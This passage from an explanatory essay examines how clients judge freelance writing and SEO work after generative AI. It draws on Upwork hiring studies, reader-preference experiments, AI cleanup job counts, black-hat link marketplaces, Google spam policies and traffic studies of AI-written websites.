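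Siddiq and Zhang summarize three such studies. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters in an online labor market. Freelancers' letters became more tailored, but tailoring became less predictive of callbacks. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that the advantage from customizing a letter shrank as customizing took less effort. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can make screening less accurate, because it makes letters look better and narrows the gap between letters from more and less expert people.

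The first two findings are partly encouraging, since they suggest that employers stop rewarding a polished letter once anyone can produce one. That protects a client from paying extra for an uninformative letter, but it doesn't help her find the careful writer. The third finding suggests that employers don't recover all of the lost information.

AI help with applications doesn't always make them less informative. Siddiq and Zhang also cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025), in which writing assistance on resumes increased hiring. Clearer writing may reveal ability that poor prose would have hidden, so the increase alone doesn't show that employers were fooled.

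Clients' own messages can lose information too. According to Siddiq and Zhang, Wiles and Horton (2026) found that AI-written drafts made job posts more generic and less informative to job seekers. If the shop owner's post asks for "engaging, high-quality content" without mentioning that she needs customers, even a careful writer has little information about her goal.

Applications that take little effort to write still take time to read. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that many firms report several times more applications than in earlier years. A client with a hundred proposals may look at only a few, or sort them by price.

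### What predicted hiring after ChatGPT

Siddiq and Zhang examined whether freelancers' profiles and prices predicted their work differently after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Every freelancer had started at least one contract in 2022 and still had a searchable profile in March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang divided the information in each profile into four groups: self-presentation (the freelancer's title, description and skills), credentials (education, employment and portfolio), reputation (earlier contracts, badges and client feedback) and the posted hourly rate. They call the first three human-capital signals. They used software to turn the text into numbers, so they didn't have to decide in advance which words or degrees mattered.

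They then fitted a model for each quarter to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win, and used Shapley values to split each prediction among the four groups. This method fits the model with each of the 16 possible combinations of groups and averages how much adding a particular group changes the prediction. Reputation has a large positive value for a freelancer whose reviews raise the predicted number of contracts whichever other groups are in the model.

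The last step was a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one. Siddiq and Zhang measured each kind of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less at the same quality. Translation had the highest score, 0.80, which they rescaled to 1. Content writing scored 0.615 before rescaling, and audio production scored 0. The comparison would show the effect of AI if nothing else had changed the gap between these kinds of work.

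After ChatGPT's release, the predictive importance of the three human-capital groups fell by a combined 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work. The importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the four quarters to March 2026, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The four values must add up to predicted demand, measured against the quarter's average. Demand for the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work, so the values had to fall overall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. The 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that clients care 7.8% less about skill. Profile text also shows a freelancer's trade, so when clients order fewer translations, a translator's profile predicts less work even if clients compare translators exactly as before. The rise for price is more informative because it happened despite the overall decline.

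Siddiq and Zhang therefore ran two tests that were more direct. They first split freelancers by how much their profiles had helped them before ChatGPT. The top half's lead in demand narrowed 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and 10.3% more in the last four quarters. They then split freelancers by price. Demand shifted toward the cheaper half by 3.2%, which could have been chance, and by a clearer 7.9% in the last four quarters.

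These results are less secure when tested against randomly assigned exposure scores. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among 102 kinds of work 2,000 times. Even for the last four quarters, about 17% of the shuffles produced a change in the profile gap at least as large as the real one, and about 12% did so for price. Only 0.5% produced both, so the two changes together are better evidence than either alone.

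The study takes its profiles from a single snapshot in March 2026, so it uses that month's descriptions and prices for every earlier year. It reconstructs reputation from dated contracts, however. The snapshot excludes anyone who had already closed their account. The study also doesn't include proposals or the order of search results, both of which may affect who gets hired.

The comparison group is also a problem, especially by 2026. Graphic and logo design score 0 because the measure counts only language models, not image generators. Software development scores 0.053 and digital marketing 0.016. If AI changed hiring in those fields too, the comparison probably understates its effect. Because these fields serve as the comparison group, the study provides some evidence about AI's effect on writing and translation but very little about its effect on design or SEO.

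### Neglecting quality or saving money?

Siddiq and Zhang describe the shift as commoditization, in which clients come to see different freelancers' work as much the same. The researchers had no measure of the work's quality, so they couldn't check whether those clients were right.

Clients who pay less for credentials may have noticed a real change and be saving money. Siddiq and Zhang cite several experiments in which AI improved the work of less skilled people more than that of skilled people. If two writers use the same model and deliver similar posts, paying twice as much for the one with a literature degree is a waste.

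The other reading is that AI has made the work look more alike than it is. In the earlier example, Seller A had the better appearance and Seller B the better substance. Suppose AI raises both sellers' appearance scores to 9, and A charges less. If AI also raises A's substance from 3 to 7, A's posts are worth 7.4 to the client and B's are worth 8.2, so A may well be the better buy at the lower price. If A's substance stays at 3, A's posts are worth only 4.2. A client who can see only appearance would choose A in both cases, and Siddiq and Zhang would record a contract for the cheaper seller each time.

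To tell the two apart, a researcher would need data on the posts' results, such as the traffic that cheap and expensive writers brought to similar websites. The trend over time is weaker evidence. The shift toward cheaper freelancers was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which is long enough for many clients to see results. If cheap posts had failed badly and clients had traced the failure to them, some clients should have returned to more expensive writers, but those who never traced the results would have had no reason to.

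Siddiq and Zhang don't observe individual clients' demand, and they point out that the shift could also come from a change in who was hiring. Clients who care most about quality may have left to hire writers elsewhere or to write with AI themselves. The remaining clients would then look more sensitive to price even if no client's preferences had changed.

### Clients who learn from a bad hire

Kokkodis and Ransbotham (2023), in *Learning to Successfully Hire in Online Labor Markets*, found that clients learn to trade off reputation against price. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary, clients first try cheaper, less reputable freelancers, then move toward more reputable ones after unsuccessful outcomes.

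This is good evidence that clients don't always buy whatever looks cheapest and best on the day. It also fits with Siddiq and Zhang's results better than it first appears to, because experienced clients could be moving toward reputable freelancers while new clients, or clients who think AI has made reputation less important, shift the overall market away from them.

The shop owner can learn this way only from failures she recognizes, and a missed deadline is easier to recognize than a well-written post that attracts no customers. Even when she notices that a post has failed and hires a more reputable writer, that writer's reputation comes largely from ratings other clients gave at delivery.

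## Do buyers of writing pay for text that does its job?

Clients order far less writing from freelancers than they did before ChatGPT. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of more than 36,000 sampled conversations, but about 1.3% of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the next year, their share of all posts dropped by another 0.57 percentage points, or nearly a third of what remained.

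Chin and colleagues suggest that people now use ChatGPT to draft blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions that they would otherwise have paid someone to write. Across all kinds of work, the data fit this explanation only loosely. If ChatGPT were simply replacing freelancers, the work people most often do in ChatGPT should lose share on Upwork and the rest should gain it. That happened in 43 of 63 kinds of work. They also can't match a ChatGPT conversation to a job that somebody decided not to post, and they acknowledge that their data can establish little about whether ChatGPT is replacing freelancers.

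Vollna, a firm that collects data on Upwork jobs, found a steeper fall in writing posts, 32% during 2025. Mediabistro's *Freelance Writing Jobs in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the figure to Vollna's *Upwork Market Report*, which covered 2.2 million projects, and adds that no other category fell as far. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives more of Vollna's figures. Posts fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. IT posts fell almost as much as writing posts, so some of the 32% fall probably has causes that aren't specific to writing.

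Upwork's managers blame AI for part of the decline. In MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Hayden Brown told investors that faster adoption of AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, because clients were doing simple tasks with AI tools. Chief financial officer Erica Gessert also blamed tariffs, energy prices and interest rates, and said that some customers had turned to AI because money was tight. In those cases, both AI and the economy contributed to freelancers losing work.

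Gessert also estimated that tasks at risk from AI accounted for about 10% of spending on the platform, down from 11% a year before. This offers limited reassurance, because the share also shrinks when clients stop posting exposed jobs. Similarly, Upwork reported record spending per client in the third quarter of 2026, but an average rises when the smallest contracts disappear. Contracts of $100,000 or more also increased by 7%, however, so there was some real growth among the largest contracts.

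Other data don't show the largest declines in small jobs. Ovcharenko (2026), whose company GigRadar sells tools to Upwork freelancers, counted 14.2% fewer jobs in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Fixed-price jobs above $5,000 fell by 18.8% and those under $100 by 12.2%. GigRadar counted job posts over a single quarter, while Brown described contract activity over an earlier period, so both could be right. According to Upwork's hiring report for August 2025, demand for content writing grew by 15%, mostly in high-value work. That growth could have happened in the same year as the 32% fall Vollna reported, if fewer clients were posting jobs and the remaining ones were spending more.

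### Why falling demand says little about quality

None of these figures measures the text that clients ended up with. A client who stops hiring writers may be publishing worse posts, equally good ones or none at all.

Chin and colleagues cite Noy and Zhang (2023), who found that generative AI can improve productivity and quality in professional writing. A client who gets a better draft from ChatGPT than from a cheap freelancer has lost nothing by switching. Demand may also have fallen because some clients noticed that years of blog posts had brought them no customers.

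Even a client who accepts worse text may be making a sensible choice, because she can come out ahead if it costs her enough less. In an earlier example, also with invented numbers, a careful post took $200 of a writer's time and brought in $240, so a client who paid $200 for it gained $40. Suppose an AI post takes $10 of the client's own time and brings in $60. She gains $50, even though the post is worth only a quarter as much.

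A low price also gives buyers less reason to check whether the text works. If the AI post brings in nothing, the shop owner has lost $10, which is hardly enough to justify an afternoon studying her traffic figures. After a hundred such posts she has lost $1,000, but no single purchase was large enough to make her investigate.

Writing the posts herself with an AI assistant also changes who judges them, because she both decides what to ask for and approves the answer. A freelancer might have told her that nobody searches for her topics, though one who wanted the order might have kept quiet. She may do well on her own, because she knows her products better than a stranger working from a short brief, and she can rewrite a failed post in July for almost nothing. But she is no better at judging a new post than she was at judging a freelancer's work, and she may now be the only person who reads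 it before it goes up.

Mediabistro also reports data from the finance company Ramp showing that more than half of the businesses that spent money on freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. The platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. Companies use those models for much besides writing, so most of that money probably didn't pay for work a freelance writer would have done.

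Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes research finding that contracts and earnings on Upwork fell further for freelancers with strong records than for others in the same occupation. The researchers suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce comparable work, but, like Siddiq and Zhang, they did not compare the work itself.

### What readers can judge quickly

Experiments on literary writing show how far readers can trust a quick reading, at least on style. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people who were not poetry experts a mix of poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to attribute the AI poems to a human than the poems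 humans had written. In a second experiment, people rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

Expert readers can judge very differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training and several AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A group of 159 expert and lay readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower numbers mean a preference for the human writing.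 Lay readers' results were mixed.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the AI passages (odds ratio 1.87 for quality), and lay readers shifted in the same direction. Much of the change came from removing features, such as clichés, that had marked the text as AI-written. The gap between expert and lay readers therefore depended on how the developers had prepared the model. Both experiments also used models much older than those on sale in late 2026, so a client who hires an editor to catch bad AI prose may be getting less for the money each year.

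Lay readers are the right judges of some writing. A poem in a birthday card is meant to please the recipient, so the recipient is the right judge of it, expert or not. The same applies to some commercial writing, because a shop's customers are mostly lay readers too. An advertisement that a professor of literature finds trite may still sell well.

But these readers were judging poems and literary passages, where a pleasing style is much of what a buyer wants. They didn't have to assemble a shelf from the text or make a decision based on its facts. If an elegant sentence makes a false claim about a medicine, a pharmacist would notice, but an expert in prose may be no more likely to notice than the shop owner.

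### When somebody else has to use the document

Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the original definition of *workslop*, an office workers' term for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but has too little substance to advance the task. The recipient has to interpret it, correct it or redo the work.

The definition comes from *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), by Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Of these, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and those recipients estimated that they lost nearly two hours per incident. Both figures are self-reported, and respondents gave them after the researchers had described the problem. The survey also has no baseline from before AI, when colleagues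 already sent each other useless work.

The person who buys a piece of writing may not be the person who has to deal with its failures. Suppose a marketing manager commissions a guide for the sales team, finds it impressive and approves it. A salesperson opens it in front of a customer and discovers that it never mentions the price. The problem took only a day to appear, much less time than it would with a blog post, but the salesperson who found it had no say in the purchase. Unless the salesperson tells the manager, the same writer or AI tool will get the next job.

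Such complaints sometimes reach the top of a company. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has objected to people sending coworkers unreviewed AI output, according to *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026). An employer can also see the hour the sender saves and the two hours the receiver loses, and has a reason to care about the total. The people who read a freelancer's work are usually outside the client's company, and the time they waste never appears in its accounts.

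### Paying people to repair AI work

Some clients notice when AI output has failed and hire people to fix it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarizes figures that the Guardian obtained from the platform Freelancer.com. Listings for correcting AI work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. If the counts for the two dates are comparable, the earlier one was about 5,750.

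That is still a small business. *Humans Strike Back* (2025), a Freelancer.com press release, draws on more than 251,000 jobs posted in three months of 2025. At that rate, 10,760 listings over eleven months would be a little more than 1% of the total. Listings for repairing text make up an even smaller share, because graphic design was the largest category, ahead of video editing, proofreading and content writing.

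The definition is also loose. Freelancer.com counted listings tagged with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". The count might therefore include a company that wants a programmer to stop its chatbot inventing refund policies, but miss a client who asks for "a light edit" of an AI article. It could miss many such clients. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that nearly half of freelancers in an Upwork survey had used AI on their latest project or worked on a project involving it, but only 16% of job posts mentioned AI.

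Other platforms also report growth. Upwork told the Guardian that jobs fixing AI output had risen 70% in a year, and Fiverr said that searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than twentyfold since 2023. Search Engine Journal warns against comparing the three figures, since one counts listings, another gigs and the third searches. None of them is measured against the total amount of AI work clients produced, which would be the most useful comparison. If that total doubled while cleanup jobs rose by 87%, the proportion needing repair fell slightly.

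Freelancers complain that clients expect repairs to be quick. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book. At his rate of $65 an hour, the fee would have covered about half an hour per illustration. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card in a tarot deck of about 100, removing extra fingers and a figure's second left foot.

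A client in that position pays twice for that job, but she may still save money over many jobs. Suppose a new post costs $200, an AI draft costs $10 of her time, and repairing a bad draft also costs $200. If she always starts with AI and pays for repairs only when needed, she saves money as long as more than one draft in twenty is usable. If repairs cost half as much as a new post, she saves money even if every draft needs them.

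This assumes that the client can tell which drafts are bad. An extra finger in a picture is a search attribute, which she can see before she prints the cards. An invented statistic in an article isn't, and a client who misses it will publish the article without posting a cleanup job. Listings for cleanup jobs therefore show only the failures that clients caught, so it isn't surprising that many involve pictures. A rise in listings would show the market correcting itself only if it happened because clients were getting better at spotting faults. It could also mean that AI output is getting worse or that clients are using more of it.

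Repairing AI text can improve its substance or mainly make it seem written by a person. Kiesha Richardson, a writer in Georgia, spends about half her working time rewriting AI articles, according to an NBC News report retold by the San Antonio Observer. She researches topics again and untangles awkward sentences, and she also removes signs of AI such as too many em dashes and the word "delve". Her clients often expect to pay less because they think of the job as a touch-up, and a writer on that budget has good reason to fix the dashes and skip the research.

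Clients who hire a person first the next time would be better evidence of correction. Van Linda says that people unhappy with AI results have come to him for hand-drawn work. Mediabistro mentions several writers whose inquiries recovered in late 2025 and 2026, with clients asking for subject knowledge and no AI. These accounts come from a handful of freelancers describing their own trade, and writers whose clients never came back are less likely to appear on a careers site. The platforms could settle this by tracking individual clients from a cleanup job to their next order, but the figures they have released only count jobs and searches.

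### How soon bad writing shows

Buyers of writing have very different chances to learn, depending on what they buy.

| Kind of writing | When failure can show | Who is likely to see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Sales copy on a busy website | Within days | The company, in its sales figures |
| Technical manual | When someone follows it | A customer or support worker |
| Internal report | When a colleague uses it | The colleague |
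| Company blog | After months | Possibly nobody |

Sales copy is the kind of writing that comes closest to getting a fair test, since a website can show each visitor one of two versions at random and count who buys. But the test needs a lot of visitors. Suppose 2% of visitors buy after reading the old copy and 2.5% after reading the new. To detect that difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the seller must show each version to about 14,000 people. A retailer with 10,000 visitors a day would finish in three days. A shop with thirty visitors a week would need about eighteen years, so for its owner the copy is close to a credence good.

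Sales are also a proxy. Copy that describes a jacket as waterproof when it is only showerproof may win the test this week but lead customers to return the jackets in November. The company can catch this if it waits to count returns before declaring a winner.

Some clients ask to see results when those results are easy to count. Huxiu describes a $2,000 job that an online retailer posted on Upwork in October 2026 for AI-made video advertisements. Applicants had to show earlier advertisements with their click-through rates and sales per dollar spent. This is only one listing, and it is for video rather than writing, but a buyer who hires this way considers much more than polish.

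A technical manual is easier to test than its reputation suggests. A company that sells shelves can give the draft to someone who has never assembled one and watch for an hour to see where they get stuck. It has a reason to do this, because confused customers call support and return products. But small trials usually miss rare errors. If a missing warning would harm one customer in a thousand, a trial with five people has a 99.5% chance of missing the problem, and the company can't tell from fluent AI prose where to look.

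A company blog has no obvious moment of failure. Readers who find a post dull close the page, and people who never find it can't complain. AI lets the shop owner publish twenty posts for what two used to cost, so her site looks busier before she has any traffic figures.

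## Does search optimization that pleases clients bring lasting traffic?

An SEO seller typically delivers articles, links from other websites, technical changes to the client's site and a monthly report, but the client wants customers. In a 2019 survey of 1,200 business owners by Backlinko, a website about SEO, 83% said an SEO provider should be able to help them reach new customers.

A client can count the articles and links as soon as they arrive, but rankings usually take months to respond. Before an article brings in a customer, Google has to index the page (add it to the database it searches) and rank it high enough for people to see, and a searcher has to click on it and decide to buy something. The optimization provider can report a number for each step before the sale: pages indexed, ranking position, impressions (how often the page appeared in someone's search results) and clicks.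 These are all proxies for sales, and the ones that rise first, such as pages indexed, are the furthest from a sale.

### Selling links for five dollars

Search engines treat links as a kind of recommendation. Google's PageRank formula scores a page partly by how many pages link to it, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more. A shop can earn links by being worth linking to, or it can buy them. Google treats buying links to improve a ranking as spam, unless a tag on the link marks it as paid or tells search engines to ignore it. Sites that break its rules may rank lower or not appear in results.

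Lee, Webb and Ge (2014), in *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, studied this trade on Fiverr, where the standard price was then $5. In July and August 2013 they collected 89,667 listings with more than 4.3 million total sales. They read a random sample of 1,550 listings and judged that 121 offered to manipulate another website or service. Of these, 65 targeted social media, 47 targeted search engines and 9 sold visits to a website. More than half of the sampled online marketing listings offered manipulation.

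The researchers then trained software on this sample and used it to sort the other listings. It flagged 19,904 of them (23%) as manipulation, including 5,438 aimed at search engines. The researchers had found manipulation in 8% of the listings they read themselves, so the software may have flagged too many, although they scanned the titles and thought it had worked well.

The sales figures don't depend on the software. Nine of Fiverr's ten top sellers offered manipulation. The most successful sold links meant to raise clients' search rankings and made 601,210 sales, worth at least $3 million, in about two years. This seller had 100% positive ratings and more than 47,000 favorable comments.

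Clients therefore gave excellent ratings to a service that put their websites at risk of a penalty. It is less clear whether the service harmed them, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure what happened to buyers' search traffic. Some of the links may have worked for a time, and some buyers presumably knew they were breaking Google's rules. Buyers also left only about one favorable comment for every thirteen sales, so those whose rankings later fell may not have returned to complain.

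The researchers did test a similar service by paying five sellers $5 each to send followers to five new Twitter accounts. Every seller sent more followers than its listing promised, and four of the five finished within six hours. The accounts' scores on Klout, a service that rated people's online influence from 0 to 100, rose from 0 to between 16 and 20, although each account had posted only one tweet. Two months later, Twitter had suspended about a quarter of the followers.

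A buyer who rated these sellers on the day of delivery would have had good reason to give five stars, since she could count the followers and had received more than she ordered. Even the influence score was a poor guide to what she had bought, because the account with 33,284 followers scored less than four points higher than the one with 756.

Farooqi, Jourjon and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace*, examined SEOClerks, a marketplace that specialized in such services. In February 2015 they counted 39,520 services and 233,638 sales, worth at least $1.35 million. Black-hat SEO, which breaks search engines' rules, brought in about $591,000 of that, or 44%. The top-earning service was a $29 package of links to improve a site's Google ranking, which had sold 1,364 times.

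These figures don't show whether buyers were satisfied, because the researchers counted every rating, good or bad, as a sale. Repeat orders would be better evidence, but the vast majority of ordinary buyers bought a given service only once. The median buyer made two purchases in all and spent $10.

Some of the buyers who reordered were resellers. One seller offered 1,000 Instagram followers for $4 and repeatedly bought similar packages from other sellers for $2. A reseller can keep ordering as long as the next customer accepts the delivery, so even repeat business in this market can show that customers approved what was delivered rather than that it produced results.

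### What Google asks of an article

AI now lets a seller produce articles about as cheaply as the Fiverr sellers produced links, and Google has changed its rules accordingly. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. Unlike an older policy on automatically generated text, it applies whether people, software or both produce the pages. One example Google now lists is using generative AI to make many pages "without adding value for users".

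*New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that Google's changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, according to the company's own measurement.

The policy doesn't forbid AI writing. In its guidance on AI content, Google calls generative AI particularly useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content. The people Google pays to rate web pages follow similar guidelines. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, raters should give the lowest rating to pages made at scale with nothing original or useful, even if they can't tell how the pages were made. Google (2025) also calls for the lowest rating when AI text appears under an invented author's name to make it look as if a person wrote it.

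These ratings help Google test its ranking systems but don't directly change where a page ranks. Like the people who rate AI answers, the raters judge a page without knowing what happened to anyone who relied on it. The guidelines tell them to research doubtful claims only as far as the time for the task allows.

Google's ranking systems still have an advantage over the owner because they compare her posts with everything else on the subject. She may think a post on choosing a rain jacket is excellent because she has never read the other four hundred. Google can also revise its judgment at any time, whereas her star rating stays as it was. But a seller who understands what Google measures can tailor posts to those measures instead of to the owner's customers. Gizmodo reported in May 2026 that Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its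 search results.

### Success stories and what followed

Lily Ray is an SEO consultant who has spent a decade helping companies recover from changes to Google's rankings. In *It Works Until It Doesn't*, she followed more than 220 websites publicly identified as customers of AI content tools, either by themselves or by their vendors, usually in a success story. By May 2026, 54% had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% at least half, and 22% at least three-quarters.

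The sites that declined typically added pages rapidly for six to twelve months, and their traffic peaked within about three to six months of the peak in pages. Over the following year, they usually lost most of the traffic they had gained, and often ended up with less than before the articles appeared.

This makes it hard for a client to judge posts by their results. If the shop owner buys posts in January and checks their traffic in July, she will notice if nobody is finding them. But if Google promotes her posts at first and demotes them a year later, July is too early to see the drop, and the traffic figures will support her good first impression.

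Most of the declines came after the success stories appeared, partly because vendors don't publish success stories about customers whose traffic is falling. The declines still matter to the next buyer. Ray found that many companies had since deleted or redirected the pages praised in the stories, but the stories stayed online.

Some decline would be likely even if the tools did no harm. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers whose traffic fluctuates around a steady level, and it writes about the ten whose traffic rose most. Part of their rise was luck, so on average their traffic will fall back.

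Measuring from the peak makes this worse. A toy shop whose website gets 1,000 visitors a day every December and 650 every May is down 35% from its peak each May, and would count among Ray's 54%.

Ray also had no control group. Google's AI-written answers may have taken visitors from many kinds of website over the same period. Success stories from agencies that employ human writers would be a useful comparison. If half of those sites had also fallen 30% from their peaks, the AI tools would probably explain little of the decline.

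The traffic figures are estimates from two SEO software companies, Ahrefs and Sistrix, and Ray doesn't name the sites, so outsiders can't check the figures. She also has a commercial interest, because companies hire her when their traffic collapses. She acknowledges many other possible causes, including seasonality and changes that owners made to their sites, and describes her finding as a correlation.

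However, ordinary fluctuation doesn't explain the largest losses well. More than a fifth of the sites lost three-quarters of their traffic, a large drop for a business that is still operating. Ray also identified at least 40 sites whose traffic began to fall around January 20, 2026. Many had published articles that ranked the best companies in their field and put themselves first. Forty unrelated companies would not normally start losing traffic in the same week by chance, so Google had probably changed something, although it announced no update. The change might also have hurt such articles by human writers.

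A client can also benefit overall even if traffic later collapses. Suppose new articles raise a shop's visits from 1,000 a month to 3,000 over six months, and visits then fall steadily back to 1,000 over the next year. The shop has gained about 18,000 extra visits, which may be well worth the price. If traffic instead keeps falling and settles at 500 a month, the shop will lose that gain over the following three years.

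Other clients may have gained little even at the peak. Some of the declining sites belonged to companies that sell to other businesses but had published jokes, memes or lists of names. A payroll company that attracts 10,000 people looking for baby names can report impressive traffic, but it will lose almost nothing when they stop coming.

### Two thousand unedited articles

An experiment by SE Ranking, which sells SEO software, avoids the problem of choosing sites for their success. The company bought 20 new domains, covering subjects from pets to law, and published 100 unedited AI-written articles on each. The articles answered "how-to" questions that few other pages competed for. SE Ranking submitted the sites to Google and then left them alone for 16 months. Its marketing chief described the results in Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*.

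Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days. By then, 28% of pages ranked in the top 100 results for at least one search, but only 3% did about three months after publication. The share rose to 20% after Google updated its spam systems in August 2025.

| Time since publication | Pages in the top 100 | Total impressions | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 28% | 122,102 | 244 |
| About 2½ months | – | 526,624 | 782 |
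| 6 months | 3% | 706,328 | 1,062 |
| 16 months | 20% | 1,092,079 | 1,381 |

After two and a half months, a seller could have truthfully reported half a million impressions to a client. But only one in every 673 impressions led to a click, which works out to about 39 visitors per website. Over the full 16 months, the articles averaged less than one click each. If 2% of the visitors over those 16 months had bought something, the 20 websites would have made about 28 sales in total.

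The decline was real, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Search Engine Land gives the 28% once as a share of "ranking URLs" and later as a share of pages. If it refers only to the 1,419 articles that Google had indexed, it equals about 20% of all 2,000, and the 20% after August 2025 could be a full recovery. Clicks didn't recover, though. The sites received roughly 310 a month at first and about 32 a month between the sixth month and the sixteenth.

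The experiment had no human-written articles for comparison, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. Google often tries out a new site's pages in its results before moving them lower, and human-written articles on an unknown website might have declined in the same way. These websites also lacked links from other sites, internal links, and named authors. A competent SEO consultant would provide a client with at least some of those.

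The effect of the August update is also hard to explain as a simple penalty for AI text. Ten of the 20 websites had a sudden rise in impressions that lasted about two weeks, and four of those ten kept a small improvement. If Google's spam systems had targeted AI writing itself, these unedited pages should have been among the first to fall in the rankings. Perhaps the update removed worse pages that had ranked above them.

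In March 2026, SE Ranking added new AI articles to eight of the sites. Impressions rose quickly, mostly for the old articles. On the business website, they went from 458 in February to 7,750 in March. This result is preliminary and lacks a control group, but if it holds up, it suggests that a seller could easily keep a client happy by adding a few AI posts each month, so that every report shows rising impressions whether or not anyone visits the site.

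SE Ranking's customers are SEO professionals, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion that AI can speed up writing but can't replace SEO.

### AI pages that keep their place

Ahrefs, which supplied some of Ray's traffic estimates, reached a more favorable conclusion about AI writing. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, used the company's software to estimate how much of each page AI had written. Of pages ranking in the top three results in June 2026, 9% were at least 80% AI text, and 5.3% were entirely AI text. About 55% were less than 20% AI text.

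Those figures show that AI articles can reach the top, but not what share of them do. Pages of mostly AI text had the same chance of ranking as other pages if they made up 9% of all competing pages, but a much lower chance if they made up 30%. Comparing positions within the results gives a little more evidence. Pages of mostly AI text made up 8.4% of first places and 11.7% of tenth places, so they were slightly less common nearer the top.

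Law took a separate sample that included pages missing from Google's results. Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of those that were mostly AI text. Pages with less than half AI text received two to three times as many impressions as the rest. But impressions for the heavily AI-written pages were stable from June 2025 to January 2026, and again in a second group of websites from January to June 2026. Neither group showed the collapse Ray described.

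The findings may differ partly because Law counted only pages that were still online. Ray found that many companies deleted articles after their traffic fell, and Law's data could not include those articles. Total traffic can also stay stable while older articles lose traffic, if new ones gain it.

The software also makes mistakes, as Law acknowledges. If it wrongly scored 5% of human-written pages as mostly AI text, slightly more than half of the 9% of top-three pages with that score would be errors. Ahrefs sells this software along with other SEO tools, so it benefits if companies keep publishing for search engines and worry about how much AI text they use.

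Law doubts that Google penalizes articles just because AI wrote them. He thinks AI articles do worse because most companies use AI badly, publishing pages that repeat common knowledge, contain errors and include no first-hand experience. Companies that use AI heavily may also have newer, less established websites, which would get fewer impressions no matter who wrote the articles.

Ray's position is closer to this than readers might expect from her figures. She thinks AI is useful for research and outlines, and blames companies that publish as many pages as possible without anyone reviewing them.

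If they are right, the shop owner gains little by asking whether a seller uses AI. She needs to know whether her posts contain anything that other pages don't, and fluent writing gives few clues about that. Ray suggests asking whether a competitor could publish nearly the same page tomorrow with the same prompt. Before she pays, the owner can test this by giving the post's title to an AI assistant and comparing the result with the post. She won't learn whether customers will come, but the test takes five minutes and requires no knowledge of SEO.

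### Clients who notice and leave

Clients of SEO sellers are often unhappy. In Backlinko's survey, only 30% of business owners would recommend their current or most recent provider. Search Engine Land's *Only 30% of SMBs would recommend their current SEO provider, survey finds* reports that another 30% would leave a negative review.

This is far from the perfect ratings of Fiverr's top link seller. Some of the gap may be because many of the owners had paid for SEO long enough to see whether it worked. But they were also buying a different service, at an average of $497 a month rather than $5 per purchase. People may also be more candid in a survey than in a public review, as freelancers' clients were when a platform asked them for private ratings.

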